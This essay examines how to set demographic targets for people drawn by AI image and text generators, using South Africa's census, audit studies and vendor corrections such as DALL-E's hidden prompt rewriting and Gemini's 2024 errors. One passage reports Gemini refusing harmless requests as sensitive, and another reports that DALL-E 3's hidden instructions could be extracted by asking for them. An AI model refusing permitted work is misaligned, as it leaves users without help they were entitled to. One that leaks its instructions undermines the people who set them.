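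South Africa is a good place to compare the candidate populations because it has a large majority, three official minorities and a history of laws that ranked these groups. Zheng and colleagues use shares from the 2022 census, in which residents are 81.7% Black African, 8.3% Coloured, 7.3% White and 2.75% Indian or Asian.

### From a population table to a target

Turning a census into a standard for generated people takes four decisions, which Zheng and colleagues call commitments. For the prompt "a doctor in South Africa", they are:

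1. Decide what to judge and for what purpose. Zheng and colleagues judge the mix of people over many runs, since no single invented doctor is a mistake. Their purpose is a general portrayal of present-day life.
2. Decide whose representation counts, and defend the choice. The candidates include South Africa's residents, its doctors and the people who will see the result.
3. Decide how to divide the places. If every resident counts equally, Black Africans get 81.7% of them. If every official group counts equally, they get 25%.
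4. Choose the data and categories that turn the rule into numbers. A census of residents, for example, includes people who aren't citizens.

A large distance from the chosen target doesn't by itself prove unfairness. We would also have to assume that unfairness consists of distance from a fully justified target, and that the chosen target is close to that one. Zheng and colleagues leave open whether there is only one fully justified target.

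### How far do the scores move?

Zheng and colleagues measured how much changing the target changes the score, using 51,840 short texts. Each of six models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote 8,640 stories or character sketches in English. Each prompt named one of 12 places and one of six jobs (doctor, nurse, engineer, teacher, chief executive or cleaner), and ran 30 times on each model. Half of the prompts left the character's traits open. The other half told the model to state the character's gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, but let it choose them.

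When the prompts left the traits open, the models rarely mentioned any except gender, so the main results come from the prompts that asked for all four traits. The researchers compared the models' shares for race, religion and sexual orientation with those in each place's population, on a scale from 0 (identical shares) to 1 (no overlap). The models' average divergence ranged from 0.508 to 0.606. A model that matched the populations exactly would almost never have scored above 0.033 by chance.

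The researchers then kept the same texts and replaced the population shares with equal shares for every category. The score for a given place, job and trait changed by an average of 0.279 to 0.355, depending on the model. The models' overall scores changed much less (GPT-5.6 fell from 0.561 to 0.493) because some scores rose while others fell.

The change also moved between 12.8% and 40.0% of the weighted results from pass to fail or from fail to pass, when the cut-off for acceptable divergence was set at 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* found that most audits never specify a cut-off, so few would reveal such a switch.

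The headline figure probably overstates the change to expect in an audit of ethnicity. For race alone, the average change was 0.135 to 0.217, compared with 0.411 to 0.488 for sexual orientation, where equal shares are very far from those in any real population. The race results also cover only five places and 28 of the 60 possible combinations, mainly because too few texts used a label that fitted the local census.

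The prompts may also have influenced the results. In a separate test, asking for all four traits together instead of race alone changed the racial mix by 0.052 to 0.211 on the same scale. Images raise different problems, since a photographic portrait has to show a person's skin colour, which a story can leave out. The argument about targets therefore applies to images better than the numbers do.

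### Why census shares can leave people out

Matching census shares gives every resident equal weight, and a viewer who sees enough pictures gets a fair idea of who lives in the country. But most people who type a prompt see only a few pictures. If a generator draws people independently and in proportion to census shares, a group that makes up 3% of the population will be missing from 88.5% of sets of four (0.97 to the fourth power) and from about 22% of sets of 50.

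Indian and Asian South Africans, who make up 2.75% of the population, would be missing from 89.4% of sets of four images and 24.8% of sets of 50. About 45% of sets of four would show only Black Africans. A user would need 108 images to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one Indian or Asian person.

Using quotas instead of random drawing can make a large set of images match census shares, but a small set can still leave groups out. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) describes software that multiplies each group's target share by the number of images and rounds the result. For 50 South Africans, this gives 41 Black African, 4 Coloured, 4 White and 1 Indian or Asian person, which matches the census and includes all four groups. For four images, it gives three Black Africans and nobody from the other groups, with one place left over.

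Visibility and accuracy therefore hardly conflict in a large set. In a small one, somebody has to decide who gets the last place.

### The cost of a guaranteed place

Deliberate over-representation can make a small group visible even in sets of four images. Zheng and colleagues' formula for this multiplies each group's population share by a weight, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A weight above 1 favours a group. The table applies this formula and some other rules to South Africa.

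| Rule | Black African | Coloured | White | Indian or Asian | Sets of four with no Indian or Asian person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census shares | 81.7% | 8.3% | 7.3% | 2.8% | 89.4% |
| Weight of 2 for Indian or Asian people | 79.5% | 8.0% | 7.1% | 5.4% | 80.2% |
| Weight of 6.7 for Indian or Asian people | 70.7% | 7.1% | 6.3% | 15.9% | 50% |
| One Indian or Asian person in every set | 63.0% | 6.4% | 5.6% | 25.0% | 0% |
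| Three Black Africans and one person from any minority | 75.0% | 11.3% | 10.0% | 3.8% | 85.0% |
| Equal shares, drawn at random | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 31.6% |

Doubling the group's weight does little, since the group would still be missing from four sets in five. Guaranteeing it a place in every set raises its share of the people shown to nine times its share of the population and leaves less room for other minorities. Coloured people, for example, would be missing from 77% of the sets, compared with 71% if the images followed census shares.

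Research on the mass media offers an argument for accepting this tradeoff. In *The Symbolic Annihilation of Women by the Mass Media* (1978), the sociologist Gaye Tuchman reported that women were 51% of Americans, but that television had shown about two men for every woman since the early 1950s. Tuchman called this "symbolic annihilation", a term from the communications scholar George Gerbner, and argued that viewers learn from women's absence that women don't matter much. An Indian South African who asks for pictures of South Africans and never sees an Indian face could make the same complaint, even if the generator's images match the country's population shares in the long run.

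Philosophers of recognition add a reason to care about this. Charles Taylor called recognition a "vital human need". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theories of recognition hold that people depend on others' responses to form a sense of who they are. One-sided or negative portrayals make it harder for people to value themselves and their projects.

However, adding more pictures doesn't necessarily solve the problem that Tuchman described. Symbolic annihilation also includes trivialising or condemning people, and Tuchman found that the few working women on television often appeared incompetent or needed rescuing by men. Guaranteeing an Indian face in every set could create a similar problem. If the face always belonged to a woman in a sari, she would be a token, included to show that her group exists, and an emblem of the group that leaves out Indian South Africans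 who dress differently. Chinese South Africans, whom the census puts in the same category, would still be missing.

Nancy Fraser (2000), in *Rethinking Recognition*, warns that when an identity-politics movement demands respect for a group's authentic culture, it can impose "a single, drastically simplified group-identity" on people whose lives are more complicated. But Fraser also counts being "simply invisible" among the ways people lose equal standing, so her warning is not an argument for leaving a group out of the images.

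A supporter of the guaranteed place could answer that the Indian South African should be an accountant in an office shirt. This avoids the costume, although some viewers may not notice that the accountant is Indian. The group would still be overrepresented. Someone abroad who looks at 50 such sets will see 50 Indian or Asian people among 200 South Africans, when a proportionate total would be five or six. In the experiments by AlDahoul and colleagues, six pictures were enough to shift people's estimates.

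The supporter can reply that those experiments asked for a percentage, which few people work out when they look at an illustration. This is a fair point about one set of four images, but a weaker defence of a rule for every set, because people can gradually form false impressions without calculating anything.

Showing three Black Africans and one person from any minority in each set distorts population shares less. If the minorities fill the fourth place in proportion to their size, no set shows only the majority, and no group's overall share exceeds its population share by more than about 40%. But Indian and Asian people would still be missing from 85% of the sets. No rule can regularly include a group that makes up 2.75% of the population in sets of four while keeping its overall share near 2.75%.

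### Should every group get the same share?

An equal split treats no group as the normal one. It also needs no population data, so it works for prompts such as "a smiling person", for which no census exists. For South Africa, though, Black Africans would be 25% of the people shown, compared with 81.7% of the population. Each Indian or Asian resident would count for as much as about 30 Black African residents. As with Singapore, an equal split would be further from the population, measured by total variation distance, than a set showing only the majority.

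The result also depends on how officials draw the categories. If the census divided "Indian or Asian" into two groups, giving every group an equal share would raise their combined share from 25% to 40%, although the population hadn't changed. Zheng and colleagues make this objection in general terms, and it seems a decisive reason not to use equal shares to represent a country. It matters less for an artist who wants four different-looking people.

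White South Africans are the clearest example of why small groups shouldn't all be favoured automatically. They make up 7.3% of residents, but they held nearly all political power under apartheid. Giving each group an equal share of the images would more than triple their presence. Zheng and colleagues point out that a group's size doesn't determine whether it is marginalised, so even a majority can be.

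Anyone who wants images to correct past exclusion has to say which groups should appear more often, by how much and why, and which groups should appear less often. Meeting those targets wouldn't prove that a model had remedied anything. If a group makes up 10% of a population and the target is 30%, a model could show the group in 30% of its images by design or because of an unrelated mistake.

### Should doctors match the population or the medical profession?

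Workforce figures seem the natural standard for a prompt that names a job, because they describe the people who do it. Matching them also keeps inequality visible. If White South Africans still hold more than their share of medical posts, a set of images that matched their 7% share of the population would hide that. Image generators seldom match workforce figures. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* cites a study in which the images for only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5% of US workforce statistics.

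Zheng and colleagues argue that images should match population shares rather than workforce shares. They reason that a prompt for "a doctor in South Africa" asks for an invented person in a real society, so everyone in that society has a claim to appear in the role. Workforce figures reflect who got through school, training and hiring, including any discrimination along the way. Even if the figures are accurate, we can't tell from them which of those influences were fair, so their accuracy isn't a reason to copy them.

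Apartheid illustrates the argument. Its laws reserved many skilled jobs for White workers and restricted other people's access to universities, so a generator that copied the resulting workforce would repeat the exclusion in its pictures. Tuchman had a similar worry about American television, which kept showing women as housewives after more than half of women aged 18 to 64 had joined the labour force. She predicted that girls who modelled themselves on such characters might not look for work outside the home. *Gender*, an essay that looks back on this period of research, remarks on the extraordinary confidence of the period's analyses.

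But population shares have an unjust history too. From 1860, British colonists brought indentured labourers from India to Natal, and later governments restricted Indian immigration, so the 2.75% figure is partly a product of coercion. Zheng and colleagues accept that borders, migration and censuses are political, but reply that anyone living in a country is part of the public named in the prompt, whereas a job is something people achieve or are denied.

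That reply explains the difference between the two kinds of figures, but it doesn't prove that the place in a prompt should count for more than the job. Someone who types "a nurse in South Africa" has named both. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they assume place takes priority and that the wording of the prompt doesn't require it.

Their rule also gives every job the same demographic shares, which is wrong for some jobs. For "a priest at a Hindu temple in South Africa", it would make 82% of the priests Black African. They allow justifiable exceptions, and none of their six jobs depends on a person's religion or ancestry.

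The choice of population can change the score for a single job much more than it changes the average. Zheng and colleagues compared the gender of characters in the American stories with workforce figures instead of population figures. The average divergence rose by only 0.030 to 0.061, but the scores for individual jobs moved by an average of 0.139 to 0.166. An all-female set of characters is close to the real workforce for nurses but very far from it for engineers.

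The argument succeeds against the view that images need only match the workforce. Population shares seem the better default for a storybook or a careers poster, but they are a poor guide for a picture that viewers will take as evidence of who does the job now.

### The user's own community, or no target

When a prompt names no place, a generator could draw people like those around the user. A teacher in Durban who asks for "a doctor" would then get South African faces instead of a global mix like the one Wei and colleagues used as their reference. This would help people like the Stable Diffusion users who told Ghosh and colleagues that they couldn't find themselves in the pictures.

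It is hard to decide what the user's community is. Software would have to guess it from a location, a language or personal data, and Zheng and colleagues note that a community can't be identified from an English prompt. A narrow definition could be worse than a wrong guess. Apartheid laws segregated South African neighbourhoods by race, so a generator that matched the user's street could show White users White doctors and Black users Black ones. Matching national shares avoids this. If the prompt names a country, the user's community shouldn't replace it, since a Norwegian who asks for images of South Africans doesn't want them to match Norway's population.

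An auditor can also reject targets altogether and report that a group is missing, or that one type of face dominates, without naming a correct percentage. Another approach, which *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* calls performance parity, is to require equally good pictures of every group on request. For South Africa, the prompt "an Indian South African engineer" would have to produce pictures as good as those for "a Black South African engineer".

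These checks are useful, but they don't determine which ethnicities to show when a prompt doesn't specify one. Without a target, each group's share of the images will depend on the generator's training and tuning. Asking for more variety also implies a target, because variety measured by entropy is highest when every group has an equal share. Setting a minimum share for each group still requires developers to choose the groups, the minimums and how to allocate the remaining images.

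### Does the answer depend on the use?

A school textbook has room for many pictures, so its publisher can match each group's share of the census and still include every official group. Ethnic quotas don't guarantee variety within a group, but the publisher can also vary jobs, clothes and settings. In a chapter on employment, a picture meant to show who works as a doctor today should match the makeup of the medical workforce, preferably with the real figures beside it.

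*INFELM* (2025), a framework for testing image generators, identifies income and jobs, self-image, and sense of belonging as areas where stereotypes are especially likely to do damage. This is one reason to be stricter about a careers poster than about a background crowd in a game. Fraser gives another. She argues that people lose equal standing more through how institutions work than through images alone, so a school or an employer that always shows the same group is a more serious case than a private user who does so.

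An advertisement with four people is different because it is meant to appeal to customers, not to represent the whole country. Including an Indian South African family is easy to defend, especially in Durban, where many Indian South Africans live. But if every advertiser puts the same family in the same corner of the picture, the objection about tokenism applies again.

An image of a historical scene should match the record of who was there. Only White people could sit in South Africa's parliament in 1965, so an image of it that matched the country's population would be false and would hide the exclusion. Gemini made a similar error in 2024 when it showed people of colour as Nazi soldiers. A novelist could still ask for an imagined parliament with members from every group, provided that readers know it is imagined.

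A single portrait shows only one person, so it can't match the mix of groups in a population. If a generator follows South Africa's census over many requests, about one user in 36 will get a portrait of an Indian or Asian South African. When it matters who is shown, asking the user whom to draw would be better. Otherwise, a developer can only choose how likely each group is to appear.

### Who should decide?

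Nizam and Davis let users set the target as equal shares, published statistics or their own percentages. A language model looks up the statistics, and the software records the target, the sources and a confidence score so that others can check them. This approach suits people who know what their images are for. Nizam and Davis don't claim to know the correct target, and they acknowledge that a user may choose a biased one.

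Someone still has to set the default for users who don't choose. If the language model finds no reliable statistics, the software gives equal shares to six skin types unless the user specifies otherwise. Users can also apply statistics to the wrong population. In one worked example, the target for "a doctor" is 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. A user who didn't check the source could apply those shares to a country where 82% of people are Black African.

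Developers could at least publish their default targets and the reasons for them, so that people could dispute both. Governments could set targets instead, although American law limits public bodies' use of racial quotas. A state's categories also reflect its history. South Africa's four official groups, for example, descend from the classification that apartheid governments used to assign people different rights.

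The people depicted also have a say in how they should look. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes a way for a community to define this. Members collect and annotate 400 photographs, and a community leader rates about 300 generated images from 1 to 5. The researchers then train a model to predict the leader's ratings. They tried this with two disability organisations in Kenya and one in the United States, but not with ethnic groups.

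The images needn't match a statistical average. Blind Kenyans wanted pictures of blind people in schools and careers, partly to counter the belief that educating them is pointless. A census of blind people's current jobs would have been a poor guide to the images they wanted.

However, the method relies on one leader's ratings, even though that leader consults the community first. Fraser warns that claims to speak for a group can hide struggles within it over who has the authority to represent it. An Indian South African organisation might prefer pictures of weddings and temples that some younger members find stifling. Communities are also better judges of how their members should look than of how often they should appear. Each could reasonably ask for a place in every set of four pictures, so they can't settle among themselves how to share the set.

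## Have attempts to correct the defaults worked?

Corrections have made some generators draw a wider range of people, but several have caused new mistakes. Hidden instructions made the people in DALL-E's images more varied, but also put a Filipino man into a picture of potato kings. After Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people, Gemini drew Black soldiers in Nazi uniforms. Researchers can now train a model to generate people in roughly the proportions of race, gender and age they choose, although people within each group may still look alike. Most of this work concerns prompts such as "a doctor", so there is little evidence on whether corrections make pictures of a country's people match its population.

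### Words the user never sees

In July 2022, OpenAI changed how DALL-E 2 handled prompts that described a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the aim was for pictures to "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". In the company's own test, users were 12 times as likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. This result is hard to interpret without a starting figure, because the share could have risen from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

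OpenAI didn't explain the technique. Users inferred that it added words to their prompts, because when they asked for people holding signs, some of the signs read "black" or "female".

Another of OpenAI's safety measures, filtering the training images, had made the defaults worse. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that the filtering created or amplified bias towards certain demographics. The company tried to undo only this added bias, not the imbalance already in the unfiltered images. For DALL-E 3, it loosened its broad filters on sexual and violent images and added narrower ones, partly because the sexual images it had filtered out included a disproportionate number of women.

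DALL-E 3 came out in October 2023 as part of ChatGPT, which rewrites each request before the image model receives it. In an early trial, the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a document describing the product's risks and tests. OpenAI then tuned ChatGPT's instructions so that it would describe more diverse people. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* reports that anyone could see these instructions by asking for them. They required ChatGPT to specify gender and race "in an unbiased way" for subjects with a history of bias, such as jobs.

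OpenAI scored several versions of this system on how closely the rewritten prompts followed its guidelines. The original instructions scored 60.8 and the tuned ones 64.0. When a second language model revised the rewritten prompts, the score rose to as much as 77.1. OpenAI released the version that scored 64.0 because it was faster and simpler, so users got only about a fifth of the largest improvement achieved in testing. The scores rate the prompts, so they don't show how much the images changed.

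The rewriting had side effects. In one of OpenAI's examples, it added a middle-aged Filipino man with curly hair and a young white woman with freckles to a prompt about tiny potato kings in a palace. In another, adding the word "Japanese" to a description of an old man reading a newspaper in a park changed the blurred scenery behind him as well as his face. An instruction to vary people's ethnicity can therefore also introduce a stereotyped setting for each group.

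Specifying one person's ethnicity in a prompt can also affect how another person in the image looks. OpenAI tested a prompt for a concert scene that gave the guitarist's ethnicity but not the violinist's. When the guitarist was described as Asian, the violinist tended to look Asian too, but the word "African" did not have the same effect. A rewritten prompt therefore has to describe everyone in a scene to produce a mixed group reliably.

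Adobe's Firefly probably diversifies the people it draws too, which may be why it showed only Asian women as Australian mothers in Leaver and Srdarov's test. In March 2024, the news site Semafor reported that Firefly had drawn Black soldiers fighting for Nazi Germany, the same error that had embarrassed Google a few weeks earlier.

### How Gemini's correction ignored context

Google added pictures of people to its Gemini app in early February 2024 and paused the feature about three weeks later. Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024) describes images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and an apparent refusal to draw white people. *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, by the Google executive Raghavan (2024), says that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range".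 It adds that Gemini had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests as sensitive.

Raghavan doesn't specify whether the tuning changed the image model, the prompts or both. If it worked like OpenAI's hidden instructions, the error could have arisen in four steps:

1. A user asks for "a German soldier in 1943".
2. The software checks whether the prompt names an ethnicity. It doesn't, so the software treats the soldier's ethnicity as open.
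3. The software adds a range of ethnicities to the prompt.
4. The image model follows these explicit words, even though nearly all its pictures of German soldiers from that period show white men.

It is a mistake to vary ethnicity whenever a prompt leaves it out. "A football player" and "a German soldier in 1943" both leave it out, but the place and date in the second prompt largely settle it. A developer could write exceptions for famous cases, such as Nazi soldiers, but a list would miss many others, such as South Africa's parliament in 1965. To handle those, the software has to account for who was there before varying ethnicity.

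In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether instructions to diversify people make pictures of historical events less accurate. Their benchmark, DoFaiR, has 756 fact-checked test cases about the race and gender of people in such events. When the researchers told DALL-E 3 to diversify the people, its pictures included more groups but matched the historical record less well. They then had a language model recall or look up who took part in each event and add those facts to the prompt. This made the pictures significantly more accurate while keeping them diverse.

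That remedy suits events with a good historical record. It is less useful for a prompt such as "a Singaporean", because the language model could look up the census but would still need a method for choosing one person from it.

Diversifying the people in images doesn't always make the images less historically accurate. Six women programmed ENIAC, an American computer from the 1940s, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 mostly drew its programmers as men. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* measured a gap of 0.69 between the model's pictures and the top 100 Google image results, most of which showed women. Fair Diffusion, a method that evens out gender, reduced the gap to 0.32. Its pictures were closer to history than the default ones, although about half of the programmers in them were still men.

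The researchers describe the Google results as a women-only reference, but their scores imply that about 65% to 79% of the people were women, depending on how they scaled the scores. Search results can therefore be a poor substitute for a historical record.

### What OpenAI measured in 2025

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares DALL-E 3 with 4o image generation, a newer model built into ChatGPT. The prompts asked for individuals, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", and for groups, such as three construction workers. The table shows the racial labels of the people in the pictures.

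| Racial label | Individuals, DALL-E 3 | Individuals, 4o | Groups, DALL-E 3 | Groups, 4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90% | 67% | 81% | 64% |
| Black | 0% | 19% | 3% | 21% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% | 13% | 4% |
| Southeast Asian | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Indian | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Latino | 1% | 5% | 2% | 6% |
| Middle Eastern | 2% | 5% | 1% | 1% |

White people became less dominant, but Black people accounted for most of the increase in other groups' share. East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian people together fell from 7% of the people shown to 4%, although more than half of the world's people live in those parts of Asia. A single diversity score would not have shown this decline, because the overall mix became more even.

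DALL-E 3's figures are surprising because OpenAI had already tuned ChatGPT to describe more diverse people. The trial users' pictures in 2023 showed mostly women, while 86% of DALL-E 3's individuals in the 2025 test were men. The two sets of prompts probably asked for different kinds of people, which could explain the difference in gender. But if the tuned instructions were still in use, they can't have done much to make the individuals in the 2025 test racially diverse.

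OpenAI also ran each prompt 20 times and counted the prompts that produced more than one racial label. For prompts depicting individuals, the share rose from 52% with DALL-E 3 to 85% with 4o. This measure is easy to satisfy, because one image in 20 with a different label is enough. A generator that drew White people 96% of the time for every prompt would still produce more than one label for about 56% of prompts, a higher share than DALL-E 3's.

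By the same measure, only 46% of the prompts for individuals produced both men and women in 20 tries with 4o. The rest produced the same gender every time. Women made up 21% of individuals overall, but someone who asked for a doctor didn't necessarily have a 21% chance of seeing a woman.

The third measure was entropy, on a scale from 0 (everyone in one group) to 1 (equal shares). For the race of individuals, entropy rose from 0.13 to 0.36. OpenAI says it doesn't assume a single correct balance. But it plans to use entropy and the share of mixed prompts to judge its future work on gender, so in effect it is aiming for equal shares of men and women.

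A separate test checks for errors like Gemini's. DALL-E 3 produced the expected attributes 92% of the time and 4o 97%. One prompt is "The founding fathers", for whom a fixed race and gender make sense. Another is "A stereotypical Indian person", for whom OpenAI also expects no variation. The word "stereotypical" invites a caricature, but India's people vary widely in skin tone and appearance. Midjourney's old men in turbans could pass this test, because a generator scores higher if it always draws the same kind of person.

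None of these tests compares the people shown in pictures of a country with that country's population. OpenAI accepts that its choices may not match the make-up of any particular culture or region. Its long-term goal is for pictures from underspecified prompts to reflect the user's location more closely.

The tests also don't measure how much people within a group resemble one another. Snyder, in *ChatGPT made pictures of 1,125 people at work*, found that ChatGPT drew white men by default but often produced a happy Black woman with a laptop, for instance when the person worked in human resources. Snyder guesses that OpenAI was trying to cover up bias in its training data. Repeating one character can raise a group's share of the images without showing any of the variety within the group.

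### Newer cards report less

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) don't report the racial or gender shares of the people depicted. They report how often prompts designed to break the company's rules produce a forbidden picture. With the main 2.5 model, an unsafe picture got past the safeguards for 1.09% of these prompts, compared with 1.64% for version 2.0. These tests wouldn't detect a generator that drew every doctor as a white man, though they might detect a racist caricature because they cover hateful pictures.

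It is unclear whether the gains of 2025 lasted. In Balestri's January 2026 audit of GPT Image 1.5, DeepFace labelled only 2.4% of the people Black, compared with 19% of individuals in OpenAI's test of 4o. The two tests used different prompts and labelling methods, so the fall may not be real. OpenAI could check by running its 2025 prompts on its current model.

Google has published even less about demographics. According to its *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025), specialised teams evaluated representation, but the card gives no results. Mucher and colleagues later found that a fast version of Imagen 4 over-represented White people in pictures of occupations.

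Google DeepMind also says it evaluates representation for Nano Banana 2. But the product's February model card, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), reports only measures such as how much people like the images and how well the model edits them. Its closest measure to diversity is an automatic rating of the variety of styles in "non-natural images". Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a newer card, for Nano Banana 2.1, dated October 2026, so the February card may not reflect the company's latest tests.

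The Imagen 4 card describes two steps that could affect the defaults. Google removes AI-generated pictures from the training data so that the model doesn't learn their biases, which should reduce the risk of later models picking up narrow defaults from earlier models' images. It also uses Gemini to write captions, which could correct the tendency to mention ethnicity mainly for minorities if they described everyone's appearance in the same way, but could reinforce it if they followed the same pattern.

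### Steering the model towards chosen shares

Researchers have tried to correct the defaults without hidden instructions. Fair Diffusion (2023) adjusts the image while the model is generating it. For a prompt such as "a firefighter", it picks a gender at random and steers the image towards that gender and away from the other. The model doesn't need retraining, but someone has to list the occupations and groups in advance.

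ITI-GEN, a 2023 method, learns from example photographs. It turns each group's photographs into a short string of artificial words and adds these strings to prompts in the desired proportions. This can help with traits that are hard to describe in words, such as a particular skin tone.

Correcting one trait can leave another skewed or skew it further. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* tested several methods on pictures of chief executives. Three methods that corrected gender did much worse once the test also included race and age. One of them, UCE, did worse than the unmodified model when the test included race.

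The researchers therefore measured all the traits together. Their score, multi-group proportional representation (MPR), is

MPR = max over c of | average of c in the generated pictures − average of c in the reference |

Here c is a rule that gives each picture a number based on its labels. A simple rule might give 1 to every picture of an older Malay woman and 0 to every other picture, and the difference would be the gap between that group's two shares. The score is the largest difference that any rule in a chosen collection produces, so 0 is best.

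Suppose a generator makes 100 pictures, 50 of Chinese men and 50 of Malay women. The reference set has 25 each of Chinese men, Chinese women, Malay men and Malay women. A rule based only on gender detects no gap, because both sets are half female. A rule based only on ethnicity detects no gap either.

A rule that gives +1 to Chinese men and Malay women and −1 to everyone else averages 1 for the generated pictures and 0 for the reference, so the MPR is 1. When rules can combine all the traits in this way, the MPR is twice the total variation distance, and that distance is 0.5 here.

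The number of possible groups grows quickly as traits are added. The researchers cite a case in which 27 traits gave more than 7 billion groups, nearly as many as there are people. No auditor could generate enough images to check them all, so the set of rules has to be simpler when there are many traits.

The reference can change with the prompt. A reference for players at the 2022 men's football World Cup, for example, would contain no women, so the score wouldn't penalise a generator for drawing only men. This could prevent errors like Gemini's if someone supplies the right reference for each prompt.

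MPR isn't a good way to detect the erasure of a small group. Suppose a generator matched South Africa's census except that it replaced all Indian and Asian people, 2.75% of the population, with Black Africans. Its score would be only 0.055 on a scale that runs to 2. A developer who trained a model to reduce the score could stop long before the model generated any images of Indian South Africans.

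### Training on the score

The researchers also used MPR to retrain a generator. Each round has five steps:

1. The model makes some pictures, and software labels the people in them.
2. The program finds the rule that shows the largest gap between these pictures and the reference.
3. It stores the rule and the pictures with those from recent rounds.
4. It adjusts the model to reduce the gaps for all the stored rules together.
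5. It also penalises the model for drifting too far from the pictures that the original model would have made.

The stored rules matter because the model might otherwise fix gender, move on to race and lose its progress on gender. The penalty protects the quality of the pictures. Training reduces the sum

total gap for the stored rules + λ × difference from the original pictures

where a larger λ keeps the new pictures closer to the old ones.

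The table gives average results for occupations such as chef, nurse and taxi driver. Lower MPR scores are better, and a higher final score means the pictures fit their prompts more closely.

| Method | MPR for gender | MPR for gender, age and race | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 1.18 | 1.89 | 0.31 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.27 | 1.32 | 0.31 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
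| Training on MPR | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Training on MPR reduced the combined score by 87%, and the pictures still fitted their prompts almost as well as before. ITI-GEN reduced the score by 77%. Fair Diffusion did much worse, but the researchers had set it up to correct only gender. The MPR method also had an advantage because the researchers judged it by the same measure they had trained it to improve.

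The scores are hard to convert into percentages of people. The formula for combined rules gives a gender score of at most 1 when the reference is evenly split, but the unmodified model scored 1.18, so the researchers seem to have used a different kind of rule for this table. The set of prompts is also small. The researchers refer to seven occupations but name only six.

A larger limitation for pictures of a country is that the reference was FairFace, a collection of photographs with a deliberately balanced mix of race, gender and age. The results therefore show that training can bring a model close to equal shares. The same method should work with a census, as the researchers suggest, but they didn't retrain a model to match any country's population.

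People within a group can also look alike even when the score is low. The software reduces each picture to labels such as "female" and "Southeast Asian", so 50 copies of the same Southeast Asian woman would count the same as 50 different ones. Training could even encourage typical-looking faces, because the classifier labels them most reliably. The penalty for drifting from the original pictures might also preserve any sameness in them. AlDahoul and colleagues built separate models for racial balance and facial variety.

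Adding the right label can expose some kinds of sameness. Earlier research had found that pictures of "a person with a disability" showed too many wheelchair users and too few people with other disabilities. The MPR researchers used software to detect wheelchairs in the pictures and compared the results with US health statistics. In two of the three versions of Stable Diffusion they tested, wheelchair use showed the largest gap. Someone auditing pictures of "an Indian person" could add labels for turbans or prayer beads in the same way, but would first have to suspect the stereotype.

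### Local models and local users

Companies could also build generators for a single country, such as Kalaido, from the Indian company Fractal, which accepts prompts in Indian languages. Training a model on photographs captioned by Indians could give it more examples of ordinary Indian life, since local people have little reason to label a colleague "Indian". This might reduce the stereotype of the holy man and the mistakes foreign models make with buildings, food and clothes.

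But local photographs have their own imbalances. Indian advertising and film could lead a model to draw light-skinned people too often, and photographs from cities could leave out villagers. If wealthier people post more pictures, Dalits could remain rare or appear mainly in pictures of poverty. Nobody seems to have published a breakdown by age, region, religion or caste of the people in Kalaido's images, so it is unclear whether Kalaido has fixed the problem or replaced a foreign stereotype with an Indian one.

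Evidence from other countries is mixed. *DiffusionWorldViewer* (De Simone, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which a model tuned on Japanese data reflected Japanese culture better. However, Japan has a large ethnic majority, so this doesn't show that tuning works for a country as diverse as India. Models from outside the West can also be narrow, as Tencent's Hunyuan-DiT is in generating mostly Asian faces.

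OpenAI aims to adapt pictures to the user's location, which would let one model serve many countries. This would help with prompts that name no place, for which most models draw white people, but not with a request for "a Singaporean", because that prompt already names the country.

Using the user's location could also add stereotypes. The simplest method is to add the country's name to the prompt, but the name often brings out costumes and landmarks. A user in Cairo who asked only for "a person doing sports" could then get pyramids like those DALL-E 3 added in the WORLDVIEW study. Adding the name of an ethnic group drawn at random from the country's population would control the ethnic mix better, although that name could also produce stereotyped costumes.

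Software could instead use information about the individual user. Many people told Snyder that they had already shared photographs of themselves with ChatGPT and were surprised that it didn't use the photographs when it drew them at work. Those photographs are clearly relevant to a picture of the user, but they are a poor guide for a picture of "a teacher", because a generator that always drew people like the user would leave out everyone else.

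### Asking users or showing them the default

A generator could ask whom the user has in mind before it draws anyone. This works well for a single portrait, and it avoids Gemini's mistake in a historical scene if the user knows who was there.

Asking users which group to show can recreate the original problem, depending on the options. A menu with Chinese, Malay, Indian and other would leave Peranakans and people of mixed ancestry to describe themselves under "other". A user who chose "Malay" might still get traditional dress. Some people would find the question intrusive, and many would choose "any" to save time, so the developer would still need a default. Asking also can't help if the model hasn't learned to draw the answer, as the Rohingya man in Kiden and colleagues' workshop found.

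DiffusionWorldViewer, a free tool by De Simone and colleagues, shows users the default and lets them change it. The user enters a prompt, and Stable Diffusion makes a set of pictures. Software estimates the gender, race and age of the people in them and charts each group's share. If the user doesn't like the mix, they can change the shares, and the tool steers the pictures towards the new mix without retraining the model.

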